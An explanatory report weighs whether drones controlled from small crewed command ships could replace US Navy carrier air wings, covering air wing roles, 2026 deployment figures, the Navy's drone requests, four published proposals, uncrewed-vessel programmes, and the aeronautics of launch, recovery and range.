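# Could drone swarms replace crewed carrier air wings?

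## What a carrier air wing does

A carrier air wing is the aircraft and crews that fly from one aircraft carrier and train, deploy and fight as a unit. The United States has eleven large carriers. It has used carrier air wings in most of its wars since 1945 to bomb targets on land, attack ships, hunt submarines and protect its own fleet.

One proposal would give that work to drones. A small crewed command ship, which the US Navy often calls a mothership, would launch, direct or support a large number of drones, which would do the searching and striking. A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard, usually an aircraft but sometimes a boat or submarine. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Fifty drones flown separately by fifty operators are not a swarm, and the distinction matters because a small ship has no room for that many operators.

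### The aircraft and the people

Carrier Air Wing 8 came home in May 2026 after eleven months aboard USS Gerald R. Ford. Naval Air Force Atlantic's *Carrier Air Wing 8 Returns from Historic 11-Month Deployment* (2026) lists its nine squadrons. Four fly the F/A-18 Super Hornet, a fighter that also bombs ships and land targets. One flies the EA-18G Growler, a Super Hornet variant that jams enemy radars and radios. One flies the E-2D Hawkeye, a propeller aircraft with a large radar on its back. Two fly helicopters, the MH-60R for hunting submarines and the MH-60S for moving cargo and rescuing people from the water. The ninth flew the C-2A cargo plane, but Naval Air Force Pacific has since reported the type's last flight on 28 July 2026. Other carriers use the CMV-22B Osprey for the same job, which tilts its rotors to land like a helicopter.

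Air Wing 9, aboard USS Abraham Lincoln, has Ospreys, and a Marine squadron of F-35C stealth fighters takes the place of one Super Hornet squadron. The F-35C is still uncommon in the fleet. It first launched from and landed on a Ford-class carrier only in November 2026, according to *F-35C completes first launch and recovery trials on a Ford-class carrier* (Scanlon, 2026).

A typical carrier air wing has 44 fighters, five electronic warfare aircraft and four airborne control aircraft, on a ship that can hold about 75 aircraft in all, according to *The Future of the Aircraft Carrier and the Carrier Air Wing* (O'Hanlon, 2018). The smaller squadrons have changed little since. In 2026, Air Wing 9 had four Hawkeye control aircraft, ten MH-60R helicopters and three Ospreys, according to *More Crazy Numbers from CVW-9*, a Last Stand on Zombie Island blog post that collects the Navy's own squadron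 figures.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *World’s Largest Aircraft Carrier, Strike Group Return from Historic 11-Month Deployment* (2026) reports that nearly 4,500 sailors returned aboard the Ford. Few of them fly, since an F-35C carries one person, a Growler two and a Hawkeye five. Most of the others run the ship, repair aircraft, move them around the deck, load weapons or cook. Most of those jobs would remain if the aircraft flew without pilots.

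### How the strike group works

A carrier strike group consists of the carrier, its air wing, escorting warships and supply ships. The Ford's group had three destroyers. To protect the group, fighters intercept attackers far out, destroyers fire missiles at any that get past the fighters, and helicopters listen for submarines. The Lincoln group spread its ten MH-60R helicopters across four warships, so part of the air wing already operates from smaller ships.

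The Hawkeye is the air wing's radar aircraft. Because the Earth curves, a ship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until it is about 20 nautical miles away, while a radar at 25,000 feet can see the surface out to nearly 200. Lehman and Wills (2021) write in *Where Are the Carriers?* that in the 1980s the Hawkeye's predecessor, long-range fighters and missile cruisers gave each carrier a dome of air superiority 600 miles wide, without which no other surface ship could have survived. John Lehman was Navy Secretary at the time and bought several of the carriers, so this is an advocate's account, but the radar ranges follow from geometry.

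An attack is divided up in the same way. Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose the target is a warship 500 nautical miles away. The force has to detect the ship, establish that it is an enemy warship and not a tanker, and track it for the hour or more that the strike aircraft need to arrive. A commander has to approve the attack. Growlers jam the ship's radars, Super Hornets release their missiles, and someone then has to find out whether the ship is still fighting. If any step fails, the missiles can be wasted or hit the wrong ship. A drone that can only carry out the strike replaces just one of these steps.

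### What one wing delivers

In 40 days of major combat during the 2026 war with Iran, Air Wing 9 flew nearly 4,000 combat sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), according to Naval Today's *USS Abraham Lincoln returns home after 321 days at sea* (2026). That is about 100 a day from one ship. Over the whole deployment, the wing flew more than 13,000 sorties, or about 40 a day, averaging 2.2 hours each.

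The Navy's totals vary slightly between releases. Last Stand on Zombie Island reports that the wing used 1,499 precision weapons weighing 1.37 million pounds over a 38-day campaign, while Naval Today gives the weight as 1.5 million pounds. On either count, the wing released roughly 40 weapons a day, most of them far heavier than anything a small drone can lift. The common Iranian Shahed, a one-way attack drone that destroys itself on its target, carries a warhead of about 110 pounds. Matching the total weight of the Lincoln's weapons would take about 12,000 Shaheds, or more than 300 a day. Weight is only a rough measure of the difference in scale, since a well-placed small warhead can be as effective as a large bomb.

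An air wing can also deliver a lot of ordnance at once. A defence official told Military Times that sixteen aircraft from USS Harry S. Truman dropped 124,000 pounds of ordnance in under two minutes during a strike in Somalia in February 2025.

Those 1,499 weapons amount to about one for every two or three combat sorties. The remaining flights presumably went on patrol, escort, jamming, radar surveillance and refuelling, or returned with their bombs. One Super Hornet squadron destroyed 33 attack drones and anti-ship cruise missiles during the deployment. The four Hawkeyes flew 2,939 hours, at about four hours a flight. A replacement force that could deliver as many weapons would still need to do these other jobs.

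It would also need fuel. The Lincoln took on 20.5 million gallons of aviation fuel and met supply ships 72 times in 321 days, or once every four or five days.

The figure of 100 sorties a day comes with two cautions. First, Iran is one of the "lesser" opponents in O'Hanlon's scheme, well below China or Russia. Second, each aircraft can fly fewer sorties when targets are farther away. At a typical jet cruising speed of 480 knots, a round trip to a target 1,000 nautical miles away takes more than four hours, nearly double the Lincoln's average flight.

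Carriers spend much of their time sitting off a coast, without shooting, to reassure allies and warn off enemies. O'Hanlon calls the benefits of this largely psychological. Nobody knows how well a small ship full of drones would do that job.

### The Navy's request of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 the Navy issued a request for information, a market survey that comes well before any contract, asking companies what drones they could build for its "Air Wing of the Future". The request covers eight missions. *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets* (Trevithick, 2026) lists them under the Navy's names, and *The US Navy is eyeing next-gen carrier-based drones* (Peck, 2026) describes them in plainer words.

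| Navy's name | The work | Main aircraft for it now |
|---|---|---|
| Surface warfare | Attacking ships | Super Hornet, F-35C |
| Strike warfare | Attacking targets on land | Super Hornet, F-35C |
| Anti-submarine warfare | Finding and attacking submarines | MH-60R |
| Air warfare | Shooting down aircraft and missiles | Super Hornet, F-35C |
| Electronic warfare | Jamming radars and radios | Growler |
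| Intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting | Finding and tracking targets | Hawkeye, F-35C, MH-60R |
| Mobility | Refuelling other aircraft in flight | Super Hornet with extra tanks |
| Logistics | Resupplying the ships | Osprey, MH-60S |
| *Not among the eight* | Airborne early warning and control of the air battle | Hawkeye |

The Navy's request to industry for drones leaves a gap in airborne early warning. A surveillance drone could do some of the radar work, and the Navy may intend that. But Safekipedia's *List of United States Navy aircraft squadrons* gives the Hawkeye's primary mission as early warning, battle management and command. Its crew tell fighters where to go, coordinate urgent strikes and relay messages between units that cannot reach one another. None of the request's eight headings covers a drone for that work, so the Navy probably expects to keep the crewed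 Hawkeye. A force with no carrier would need another way to keep a large radar in the air.

For attack missions, the Navy wants drones that can deliver "effects" at least 1,000 nautical miles from the carrier without refuelling. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy seeks industry concepts for next-generation carrier-based uncrewed aircraft family* treats this as a combat radius, the distance an aircraft can fly out, do its job and still return. Trevithick points out that the wording may be looser. A drone that flew 700 miles and released a missile with a 300-mile range would arguably qualify. Either way, the figure is well beyond the F-35C's combat radius of 670 nautical miles, the longest of any current Navy tactical jet.

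The request distinguishes flight autonomy software from mission autonomy software. Flight autonomy lets an aircraft take off, navigate, land and taxi without a pilot. The Navy's examples are taxiing on deck and flying the landing pattern around a carrier. Mission autonomy chooses how to carry out a task. The Navy's examples are accepting a new task in flight, evading a threat and refuelling automatically, but not deciding to fire. Flight autonomy is more mature, and the Navy's X-47B demonstrator landed itself on a carrier in 2013.

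The drones must also use the catapults and arresting gear of existing carriers and outperform current Super Hornets and Growlers for the same deck space ("at a given spot factor"). The Navy wants "affordable mass", meaning aircraft cheap enough to buy in large numbers and risk losing, and it asks companies how fast they could raise production in a crisis. Almost all of this describes drones joining crewed aircraft on a large carrier. Senior officials have talked of wings that are at least 60 per cent uncrewed, but Trevithick notes that it is unclear when any combat drones will arrive. In September the Navy followed up with a narrower request for two prototypes of a collaborative combat aircraft (a jet drone that fights alongside crewed fighters) within three years of a contract (Camden, 2026, *Navy Issues RFI for Carrier-Based Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes*).

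In one passage, the Navy also says it is interested in drones that take off and land vertically from destroyers and mobile sea bases, which points towards the rival idea.

### Why people question the air wing

The main worry is missiles. China's DF-21 and DF-26 ballistic missiles have warheads that home in on ships, and analysts commonly put the DF-26's range at about 4,000 kilometres, or more than 2,100 nautical miles. Iran now has similar missiles on a smaller scale. On 5 September 2026 a US carrier and a destroyer evaded Iranian attacks, and Iranian channels claimed the first combat use of an anti-ship ballistic missile, the Qassem Basir. Its stated range is 1,200 kilometres, which may be exaggerated, according to TWZ's *Where Are The Aircraft Carriers?* (2026).

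The Iranian figure of 1,200 kilometres is about 650 nautical miles, and the F-35C's radius is 670. If that figure is right, F-35Cs from a carrier that stayed out of range could hit almost nothing beyond the launch site without tankers. Even the Navy's new 1,000-mile requirement is less than half the DF-26's range. Meeting it would help, because a moving ship is harder to find and hit from farther away, but the carrier would remain within the missile's range.

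The Ford cost about $13 billion to build, not including its aircraft and escorts. Carriers spend so much time in maintenance and training that O'Hanlon estimated a fleet of eleven could keep slightly fewer than three on station overseas at any given time.

Critics have called carriers too expensive and too vulnerable for a century, as Lehman and Wills recount. In 1977 the new Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that the age of the carrier was passing and that within 20 years cruise missiles, satellites and better tracking would do many of its jobs. Those technologies did take over some of the jobs, but the Navy kept its carriers. That record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of the carrier's end. It is weaker evidence about a war with China, because no US carrier has fought a comparable navy since 1945.

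### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about drones and carriers often treat three separate questions as one: whether carriers are too vulnerable, whether the aircraft need pilots, and whether the aircraft must be based together on one large deck.

Proposals differ on whether to keep the pilots and the large deck. O'Hanlon would keep ten large carriers and put long-range stealthy aircraft on them, most likely uncrewed. The Navy's July request mostly takes the same approach. Lehman and Wills consider several options, including light carriers based on amphibious ships, which would keep the pilots but have a smaller deck. Vertical-take-off drones on destroyers would do without both the pilots and the large deck.

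So a good argument on one question may not settle the others. Missiles that can sink a carrier can also sink a command ship, so replacing the carrier reduces this risk only if the command ship is harder to find or its loss matters less. A heavy jet needs the same take-off run whether a pilot or software flies it. The case for a large deck has little to do with pilots, since drones also need fuel, weapons and repairs. The Navy's big amphibious ships carry about a third as many aircraft as a carrier and cost somewhat less per aircraft over their lives. O'Hanlon still judged them the worse buy for high-end combat, because a bigger ship survives damage better, holds more fuel and ammunition, has more room for repairs and can operate aircraft in rougher seas.

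## Designs that put drones under a small crewed command ship

Four published proposals come close to giving drones all of the air wing's work. Two rely mainly on drone aircraft. The other two use missiles on uncrewed surface vessels, which are boats or ships with nobody aboard, for most strikes. Smaller crews are part of the appeal, but none of the proposals includes an estimate of how many people the force would need.

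### A carrier for drones alone

The most ambitious design is a carrier with no pilots. Commander Shugart, a submarine officer, proposed it in 2017 in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. He called the ship a CVQ and thought it might end up as a 40,000-ton version of the Zumwalt, a stealthy destroyer. That is less than half the displacement of a Ford-class carrier, which is about 100,000 tons, but roughly the size of the Navy's big amphibious ships.

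In Shugart's design, elevators feed drones to automatic catapults. A returning drone lands upright on its tail on a small pad, much as a reusable rocket does, and machines inside the hull refuel and rearm it. The ship has no long flight deck, which leaves room for defensive missiles, so it might need fewer escorts. Machines could also keep the CVQ's drones flying around the clock, whereas a crewed carrier's flying hours depend on how long its one deck crew can work.

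Shugart gave the drones most of the air wing's jobs: attacking ships and land targets, carrying out surveillance, hunting submarines and refuelling other aircraft. Fighting enemy aircraft would come later. With no pilot to bring home, a drone could also fly one way, to twice its normal combat radius. The article leaves unclear whether drones would also do the Hawkeye's early warning work, because it spells out "AEW", which normally stands for airborne early warning, as airborne electronic warfare.

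Much of this was a forecast. Shugart's examples of drones that could already scout and attack were the Predator and Reaper, slow propeller aircraft that did most of that work against enemies with weak air defences. A drone that lands on its tail needs an engine strong enough to hold up the whole aircraft, and Shugart accepted that this might reduce performance. He thought the biggest risk was getting all the separate technologies to work together, and suggested trying them first on an amphibious ship.

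He based his case for a smaller crew on a McKinsey study, which found that physical work in predictable surroundings is the easiest kind to automate. That may include moving aircraft around a hangar on a calm day, but not fighting a fire among armed and fuelled drones.

Shugart offered the CVQ as an alternative to a light carrier with crewed aircraft, which the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, had proposed for the western Pacific. He would keep the big carriers, but in safer waters, and tankers from the CVQ would refuel their crewed strike aircraft on the way to targets.

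### Ten drones on every ship

A March 2024 article in the same U.S. Naval Institute journal proposes putting about ten drones on every vessel in the Navy, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships, instead of using a special ship. These would be medium drones (Groups 3 and 4 of the US military's five size classes), which can fly fairly high and far but still fit on most ships.

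The article's example is Shield AI's V-BAT, which costs about $500,000. One F-35 costs as much as nearly 200 of them. The article adds that giving up one Ford-class carrier could easily pay for drones on every ship. The Ford's $13 billion would buy ten V-BATs for each of about 2,600 ships, far more ships than the Navy has.

But the V-BAT and the F-35 do different work. The drones in this plan would mostly scout, relay radio messages beyond the horizon, jam enemy radars and confuse enemy targeting. Teams of them could carry some weapons, and a few might deliberately fly into the path of an incoming missile. The 2024 *Proceedings* article concedes that many Group 3 drones are unlikely to carry large destructive payloads. The plan therefore leaves out most of what the Lincoln's aircraft did to Iran.

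The plan is stronger on light cargo. According to Naval Air Systems Command, loads under 50 pounds make up 90 per cent of the Navy's logistics deliveries, and in 2022 the Navy tested drones that can carry such loads up to 200 miles. That figure is a share of the number of deliveries, not of their total weight. The article acknowledges that drones this size can't bring a ship its fuel, munitions or heavy equipment.

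Each ship would still need people to look after its ten aircraft. The article suggests using either the warrant officers trained to operate the Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone or the Navy's new robotics specialists to maintain the drones, program them and monitor their missions. According to the article, this would take far fewer people than a normal squadron, but even five people per ship would add up to 500 across a hundred ships. On a destroyer, the drones would also have to share limited hangar space with the submarine-hunting helicopters.

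### Missiles in place of aircraft

Robert Allison, a Marine officer, starts from a different complaint. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he argues that carriers are still excellent at bombing targets ashore but too vulnerable to win control of the sea from a serious navy. He would build a swarm from four kinds of unit:

- Control units hold the people. They could go on a carrier, an aircraft, a command post ashore or a vessel of their own, so that the enemy can't disable the swarm by hitting one place.
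- Identify units search from the air and the sea and send back the positions of targets.
- Fire units are floating or submerged pods of long-range missiles, which surface to shoot when a control unit calls on them.
- Resupply units reload the fire units at sea without a crew.

The design covers attacks on ships and part of air defence, since some of the missiles are anti-aircraft missiles. Allison hoped that the fire units would eventually hunt submarines too. He describes reloading in the least detail, although the whole force depends on it. He bases it on K-MAX, a robot helicopter that carried supplies between Marine outposts on land. Fitting a large missile into a pod that is rolling in the waves is much harder than setting down supplies in a field.

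Allison says the answer is "not necessarily to replace the carrier". His fire units would break up the enemy's sensors and missile batteries from long range. Carriers and amphibious ships would then enter through the gaps to fly ordinary sorties and land Marines.

The most developed design comes from Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, he argues that the Navy can't afford a general fleet big enough for its worst case, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He would size the core fleet for ordinary work and campaigns as large as Desert Storm, the 1991 war with Iraq, and build "hedge forces" for the 5 per cent of problems that would overstretch that fleet. Each hedge force would be largely uncrewed, specialised for one dangerous scenario and based near where it would fight.

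Around Taiwan, drone boats, underwater drones and one-way attack drones would attack the troop transports. That would slow the invasion and give time for strikes with heavier missiles, many of them launched from uncrewed vessels carrying 16 to 32 each. Clark took that range from Hudson's wargames and modelling. A vessel with more than 32 missiles is easier to detect, and valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at it. Fewer than 16 missiles often can't get through a target's defences, so several vessels have to coordinate their attacks, which is difficult if the enemy is jamming their radios.

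Clark's command ship is a corvette, a small warship, modelled on the Israeli Sa'ar-6 or the Swedish Visby. It would carry 32 missile tubes of its own. He expected two corvettes to cost no more than one of the Navy's planned Constellation-class frigates, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost at least $1.4 billion each.

Of the four authors, Clark comes closest to proposing that drones replace crewed aircraft. If a hedge force can slow an invasion, he writes, the Navy may need less firepower from its strike fighters and could buy fewer crewed platforms or delay the next generation. But he says that drones can't stop the invasion alone and that crewed aircraft, submarines and warships would have to finish defeating it.

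| Proposal | Where the people are | What is uncrewed | Air wing work it covers | Work it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shugart | A carrier of about 40,000 tons | Catapult-launched drones | Strike, ship attack, surveillance, submarine hunting, refuelling; air combat later | Heavy cargo; perhaps early warning |
| *Proceedings*, 2024 | Every existing ship | About ten medium drones per ship | Scouting, radio relay, jamming, light cargo, some strike | Heavy strike, air combat, refuelling |
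| Allison | Control units on ships, on aircraft or ashore | Scouts, missile pods, resupply craft | Ship attack, scouting, some air defence | Sustained bombing ashore |
| Clark | Corvettes | Missile vessels, attack boats, underwater and one-way attack drones | Ship attack, and submarine hunting or air defence in chosen places | Everyday presence, large campaigns |

### What the Navy has adopted

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, argued for hedge forces in his first speech in the job. He made them policy on 9 February 2026 in a document called the Fighting Instructions, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College* (2026). Under this "Hedge Strategy", the Navy keeps its general fleet, the main battle force, and adds "tailored offsets", which are cheaper, specialised equipment, much of it uncrewed. A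 commander can build a "tailored force" for one problem from offsets, main-force ships or both.

The U.S. Navy gives money and risk as its reasons. It says the main force can deal with most challenges in most places, but designing it for every eventuality would cost too much. In January, Caudle had told a defence conference that the Navy doesn't have enough carrier strike groups and doesn't need one to guard a strait, hunt submarines or watch shipping, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy advances plans to reshuffle traditional carrier strike group model* (2026). One of his examples was clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, said in October that the Navy had since done that with underwater drones. This is good evidence for hedge forces, although mine clearance is not a main job of a carrier air wing.

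A U.S. Navy message about the future fleet still centres its battle groups on carriers and battleships. An opinion article in Breaking Defense objects that the Fighting Instructions don't set a minimum size for the main force or say how many offsets would make up for a shortage. Without those figures, it would be hard to tell when drones had begun to replace ships in the fleet rather than supplement them.

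The nearest thing to an official command ship is a frigate, the FF(X). The Navy announced it in December 2025 after cutting the Constellation class to no more than two ships, according to the Congressional Research Service. NAVSEA's *Navy Announces New Small Surface Combatant* (2025) says the frigate's main mission will be fighting other ships, but it will also command uncrewed systems. The Navy wants to launch the first one in 2028.

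Clark had asked for a foreign corvette, but the Navy chose the design of the National Security Cutter, a 418-foot Coast Guard ship with a flight deck at the back. In the Defense Daily article *New Navy Frigate Will Be “Mothership” To Control Unmanned Systems*, an official said that both helicopters and drones would use that deck. The cutter sails with more than a hundred people, a small crew compared with the Ford's. However, the cutter's deck has no catapult or arresting gear, so the heavy jets in the Navy's July request could not use it.

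The Navy has changed its plans for the uncrewed vessels that such a ship might command twice since 2024. That year it was planning a large type of 1,000 to 2,000 tons with 16 to 32 missile tubes, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024), and a separate medium type. In 2025 it merged the two into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC) programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It had cancelled MASC by April 2026, when the Senate held a hearing on uncrewed vessels.

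*Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026) explains why the Navy dropped MASC. Rebecca Gassler buys the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque sets the requirements for its surface ships. MASC would have spent another 12 to 18 months on prototypes, and Gassler told senators that dropping it would save at least a year. Instead, companies bring vessels they have already developed, and the Navy orders from companies whose vessels pass a trial at sea.

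Each vessel carries its equipment in standard shipping containers, which might hold missiles, radars, submarine-hunting sensors or supplies. The Navy had tried swappable equipment on its littoral combat ships, with poor results. Trinque said this was because the Navy had introduced new ships, new systems and a new kind of modularity all at once, and that this time the containers would hold existing systems.

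The new programme has moved quickly. The U.S. Navy (2026) picked seven companies for trials on 29 May. On 29 September it ordered 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three companies (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*). The three are Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies (Naval Today, 2026, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*). Each vessel costs around $40 million (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*).

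So the Navy is buying something closer to Allison's and Clark's ideas than to Shugart's. Its medium vessels will carry sensors and missiles. They could take over some of the air wing's scouting and attacks on ships, but the Navy hasn't presented them as a base for combat aircraft.

### Adding to carriers or replacing them

Officials have consistently said that uncrewed vessels will add to the fleet. Gassler told the senators that they "are not a replacement for the Navy's main battle force". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Admiral Jim Kilby, then the Navy's second most senior officer, had said much the same in a statement after visiting a company that develops uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense's *No longer 'experimental'* (2026) reports that one admiral expects about 45 per cent of the surface force to be uncrewed by 2045. That share is a poor guide to how much of the fighting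 those vessels would do, since one of them might carry 16 missiles and a destroyer about 90.

The Navy gives several reasons for keeping crewed ships. Gassler and Trinque expect them to keep control of the drones when the enemy is trying hardest to cut the drones off. Crewed ships can also do peacetime work that drones can't, and Clark, who wants many more drones, gives search and rescue and counter-piracy as examples. Distance matters too, because the US Navy has to cross the Pacific before it can start operating there. Trinque praised Ukraine for achieving "sea control without a navy" in the Black Sea, but pointed out that its problem was local.

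The two officials compare drones to the Scouting Force of a century ago, whose cruisers and destroyers found the enemy so that the main fleet could defeat it. The history could also suggest that scouts may come to replace the main fleet. Between the world wars, the US Navy also used aircraft carriers to scout for its battleships, and by 1945 the carriers had taken the battleships' place.

The Navy may also be too cautious. Senator Rick Scott, who chaired the hearing, complained that some admirals were opposing innovation. He said the Navy had planned the year before to cut all funding for small uncrewed vessels, until Congress put $3.6 billion into uncrewed surface vessels of all sizes. Clark wants the Navy to stop treating drones as a mere addition to the crewed force.

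There is also political pressure to keep the existing fleet. Senator Tim Kaine admitted that, without a compelling case for a new mix, he would keep pressing for more ships from Virginia, where the carriers are built. Officials' statements that drones won't replace carriers are therefore good evidence of what the Navy will buy, but weaker evidence of what drones could do.

There is no agreed measure of combat power that covers both carriers and medium drone vessels, so the argument can't yet be settled by counting. Trinque told the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026) that the Navy was trying to devise one, but said, "We are struggling with that."

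### Who looks after an uncrewed ship

On 8 October 2026 the carrier Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego with an uncrewed vessel, the Seahawk, in its strike group. The Seahawk was the first uncrewed vessel too big to stow on another ship to deploy with a carrier group, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). Cao called it "large-size", but the Navy classes it as medium. The company Leidos delivered the three-hulled prototype in 2021, unarmed, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy hasn't said what the vessel is carrying now.

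Clark told Breaking Defense that an uncrewed ship like the Seahawk can do much of a helicopter's scouting, for longer and at greater range. That would relieve the air wing of one job, although a helicopter can also attack the submarine it finds. The Seahawk can't keep up with a carrier at full speed, and Clark says in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that the Navy will need tactics to avoid leaving it behind.

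Refuelling is another worry. In the spring the Seahawk refuelled off California while following behind a supply ship, and the destroyer Chafee practised the same thing in September. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's group for uncrewed vessels, said in Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* that the Seahawk had to keep pace with the strike group and "can't be an anchor". The exercises show that fuel can be transferred at sea, but Clark warns that medium vessels might need refuelling more often than the group's other ships. Each extra refuelling brings a vulnerable supply ship forward, which shifts risk to that ship's crew instead of removing it.

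Rearming is harder still. The largest MASC vessel would have carried 16 missiles. If all 30 of the vessels now on order carried that many, they would have 480. The Lincoln's air wing used about 40 weapons a day against Iran, and at that rate the vessels would run out in 12 days. This comparison slightly understates the vessels' value, because a long-range missile can hit targets that a bomb can't reach without risking a pilot. But the carrier kept its aircraft flying by restocking from supply ships every four or five days. Changing a 40-foot container normally takes a crane and a pier, so an empty drone vessel would probably have to return to port.

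Repairs are the largest uncertainty. A Leidos executive said that every mechanical and electrical system on the Seahawk was "designed to run for months at a time without maintenance or a crew". That is the manufacturer's design aim, and it doesn't show how often the vessel has broken down. The Seahawk has at least made a long voyage, as one of four uncrewed ships that the Navy sent to the western Pacific in 2023. There is less evidence about the newly ordered types, because any trial between the Navy's selection in May and its order in September can have lasted four months at most.

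On a crewed ship, sailors repair small faults before they become big ones. A drone vessel has to carry spare systems, return to port with the fault or wait for a repair team. The Pentagon's research agency has gone furthest in removing the crew with the Defiant, which it designed with no provision for people aboard. This makes the ship narrower, but a repair team sent to it would have nowhere to live.

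The Navy's own plans call for many people to run uncrewed vessels. "These platforms require trained professional sailors," Trinque told the Senate. In January the Navy was about to set up three new divisions to run the vessels, and it intends to have squadrons of them in every fleet. Contractors already do some of the work. During the war with Iran, Gassler's office signed or extended three contracts for companies to operate or support uncrewed vessels. Those workers aren't counted as sailors, but someone still has to pay and house them.

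Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Naval News for *Can Unmanned MUSVs and NOMARS Replace the Troubled FFG-62 Frigate Program?* that uncrewed vessels also need some kind of defence, because an enemy can attack or seize them. Clark would have the corvette protect the drones as well as maintain and command them.

The budget gives a rough idea of how much this support costs. Gassler estimated about $6.2 billion for about 70 medium vessels, including upkeep, assuming each lasts five years. That is nearly $90 million per vessel, compared with a purchase price of about $40 million. If later vessels cost about the same as the first 30, more than half of the money would go on things other than buying the ships. The containers of weapons and sensors would cost another $1.5 billion.

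A carrier lasts 50 years and each drone vessel is planned to last five, so the Navy would have to buy each vessel ten times to cover the same period. Spreading the Ford's $13 billion over 50 years gives $260 million a year, enough to keep about 32 medium vessels in service. These figures exclude upkeep, weapons and aircraft for both the carrier and the drone vessels. Gassler thought the hulls might last longer than planned. If they lasted ten years, the same money would keep about 65 in service.

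## Launching, recovering and paying for the aircraft

The uncrewed vessels the Navy has ordered can carry missiles, but most of an air wing's work needs aircraft that take off, stay up for hours and come back. A ship's size limits how heavy those aircraft can be, and so how far they can fly and what they can carry, and much of the argument about small command ships depends on these limits.

### Why small ships carry small aircraft

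An aircraft leaves the deck when air flows over its wings fast enough to support its weight. Suppose a loaded jet needs 140 knots. If the ship steams through still air at 30 knots, the jet needs to reach only 110 knots relative to the deck. The run it needs equals the square of that speed divided by twice the acceleration. At half the acceleration of gravity, a good rate for a loaded jet, the run is about 330 metres, roughly the whole length of a Ford-class carrier. A catapult shortens the run to about 90 metres by more than tripling the acceleration.

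Landing is harder. Wheel brakes on a wet deck might slow the same jet at 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity, so it would need about 540 metres to stop. Carriers therefore stretch steel wires across the deck, and a hook under the aircraft catches one, stopping the aircraft in about 100 metres. Some smaller carriers have a ski-jump, an upward ramp at the bow, which shortens the take-off run by throwing the aircraft upwards so it can finish accelerating in the air, but it doesn't help with landing.

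A light propeller drone needs much less deck. If it can fly at 60 knots and the ship makes 20, about 90 metres is enough at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Many ships have that much deck or could be given it. This is why drones already fly from small ships, and why nearly all of those drones are light and slow.

Besides a deck, the ship needs space for aircraft, weapons and fuel. Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* lists the wingspan of the Navy's new tanker drone as 75 feet, compared with about 45 feet for a Super Hornet. Its wings fold, but a destroyer's hangars have room for two helicopters and little else. Weapons need protected storage and lifts to bring them up. Aviation fuel takes up even more room. The Lincoln took on about 200 tons of it a day. A week's supply at that rate would weigh 1,400 tons, a fifth of the displacement of the smallest drone carrier described below.

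### Payload, range and speed

Engineers estimate how far a jet can cruise with the Breguet range equation:

$$R = \frac{V}{c} \times \frac{L}{D} \times \ln\frac{W_0}{W_1}$$

Here $V$ is the cruising speed, $c$ is the fuel the engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust, and $L/D$ is the lift-to-drag ratio. $W_0$ is the take-off weight and $W_1$ is the weight after the fuel is burned.

A hypothetical drone weighs ten tons at take-off, with five tons of structure and engine and five tons of fuel and weapons. It flies at 450 knots with a lift-to-drag ratio of 12 and burns 0.7 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust. With one ton of weapons and four of fuel, it can fly about 3,900 nautical miles, for a radius of nearly 2,000. With three tons of weapons and two of fuel, the radius falls to about 860 miles, below the Navy's 1,000-mile requirement. Real figures would be lower, because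 these leave out the climb, time over the target and reserves for a missed landing.

Designers can get both payload and range by making the aircraft bigger. To carry three tons as far as this drone carries one, they would need a 30-ton aircraft, which is about the maximum weight of a Super Hornet. Removing the pilot saves the weight of a cockpit, an ejection seat and an oxygen system, but for a given range, the aircraft's weight still grows roughly in proportion to its payload.

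Weapons hung under the wings add drag. If they cut the lift-to-drag ratio from 12 to 9, the aircraft would lose a quarter of its range. Carrying the weapons inside avoids that loss and keeps the radar reflection small, but requires a fatter and heavier body.

A slower drone can stay up much longer on the same fuel, which makes it ideal for watching an area of sea but poor at attacking a moving ship. At 450 knots, a drone covers 1,000 nautical miles in a little over two hours, and a warship making 30 knots can move 67 nautical miles in that time. A propeller drone at 125 knots takes eight hours, by which time the ship could be 240 nautical miles away.

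### What vertical take-off costs

Vertical take-off might avoid the need for a flight deck, but the engine must then hold up the aircraft's whole weight, while a jet with a runway can take off with thrust of half its weight or less. The extra engine, or the fans and nozzles that direct its thrust, are dead weight for the rest of the flight. If they added one ton to the invented drone and the designers cut its fuel by the same amount, its radius with one ton of weapons would fall by 30 per cent, from nearly 2,000 nautical miles to about 1,380.

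The F-35B, the version of the F-35 that lands vertically, carries about a third less fuel than the F-35C, which uses catapults and arresting wires. The F-35B's weapons bays are also too small for the 2,000-pound bombs that fit inside the F-35C.

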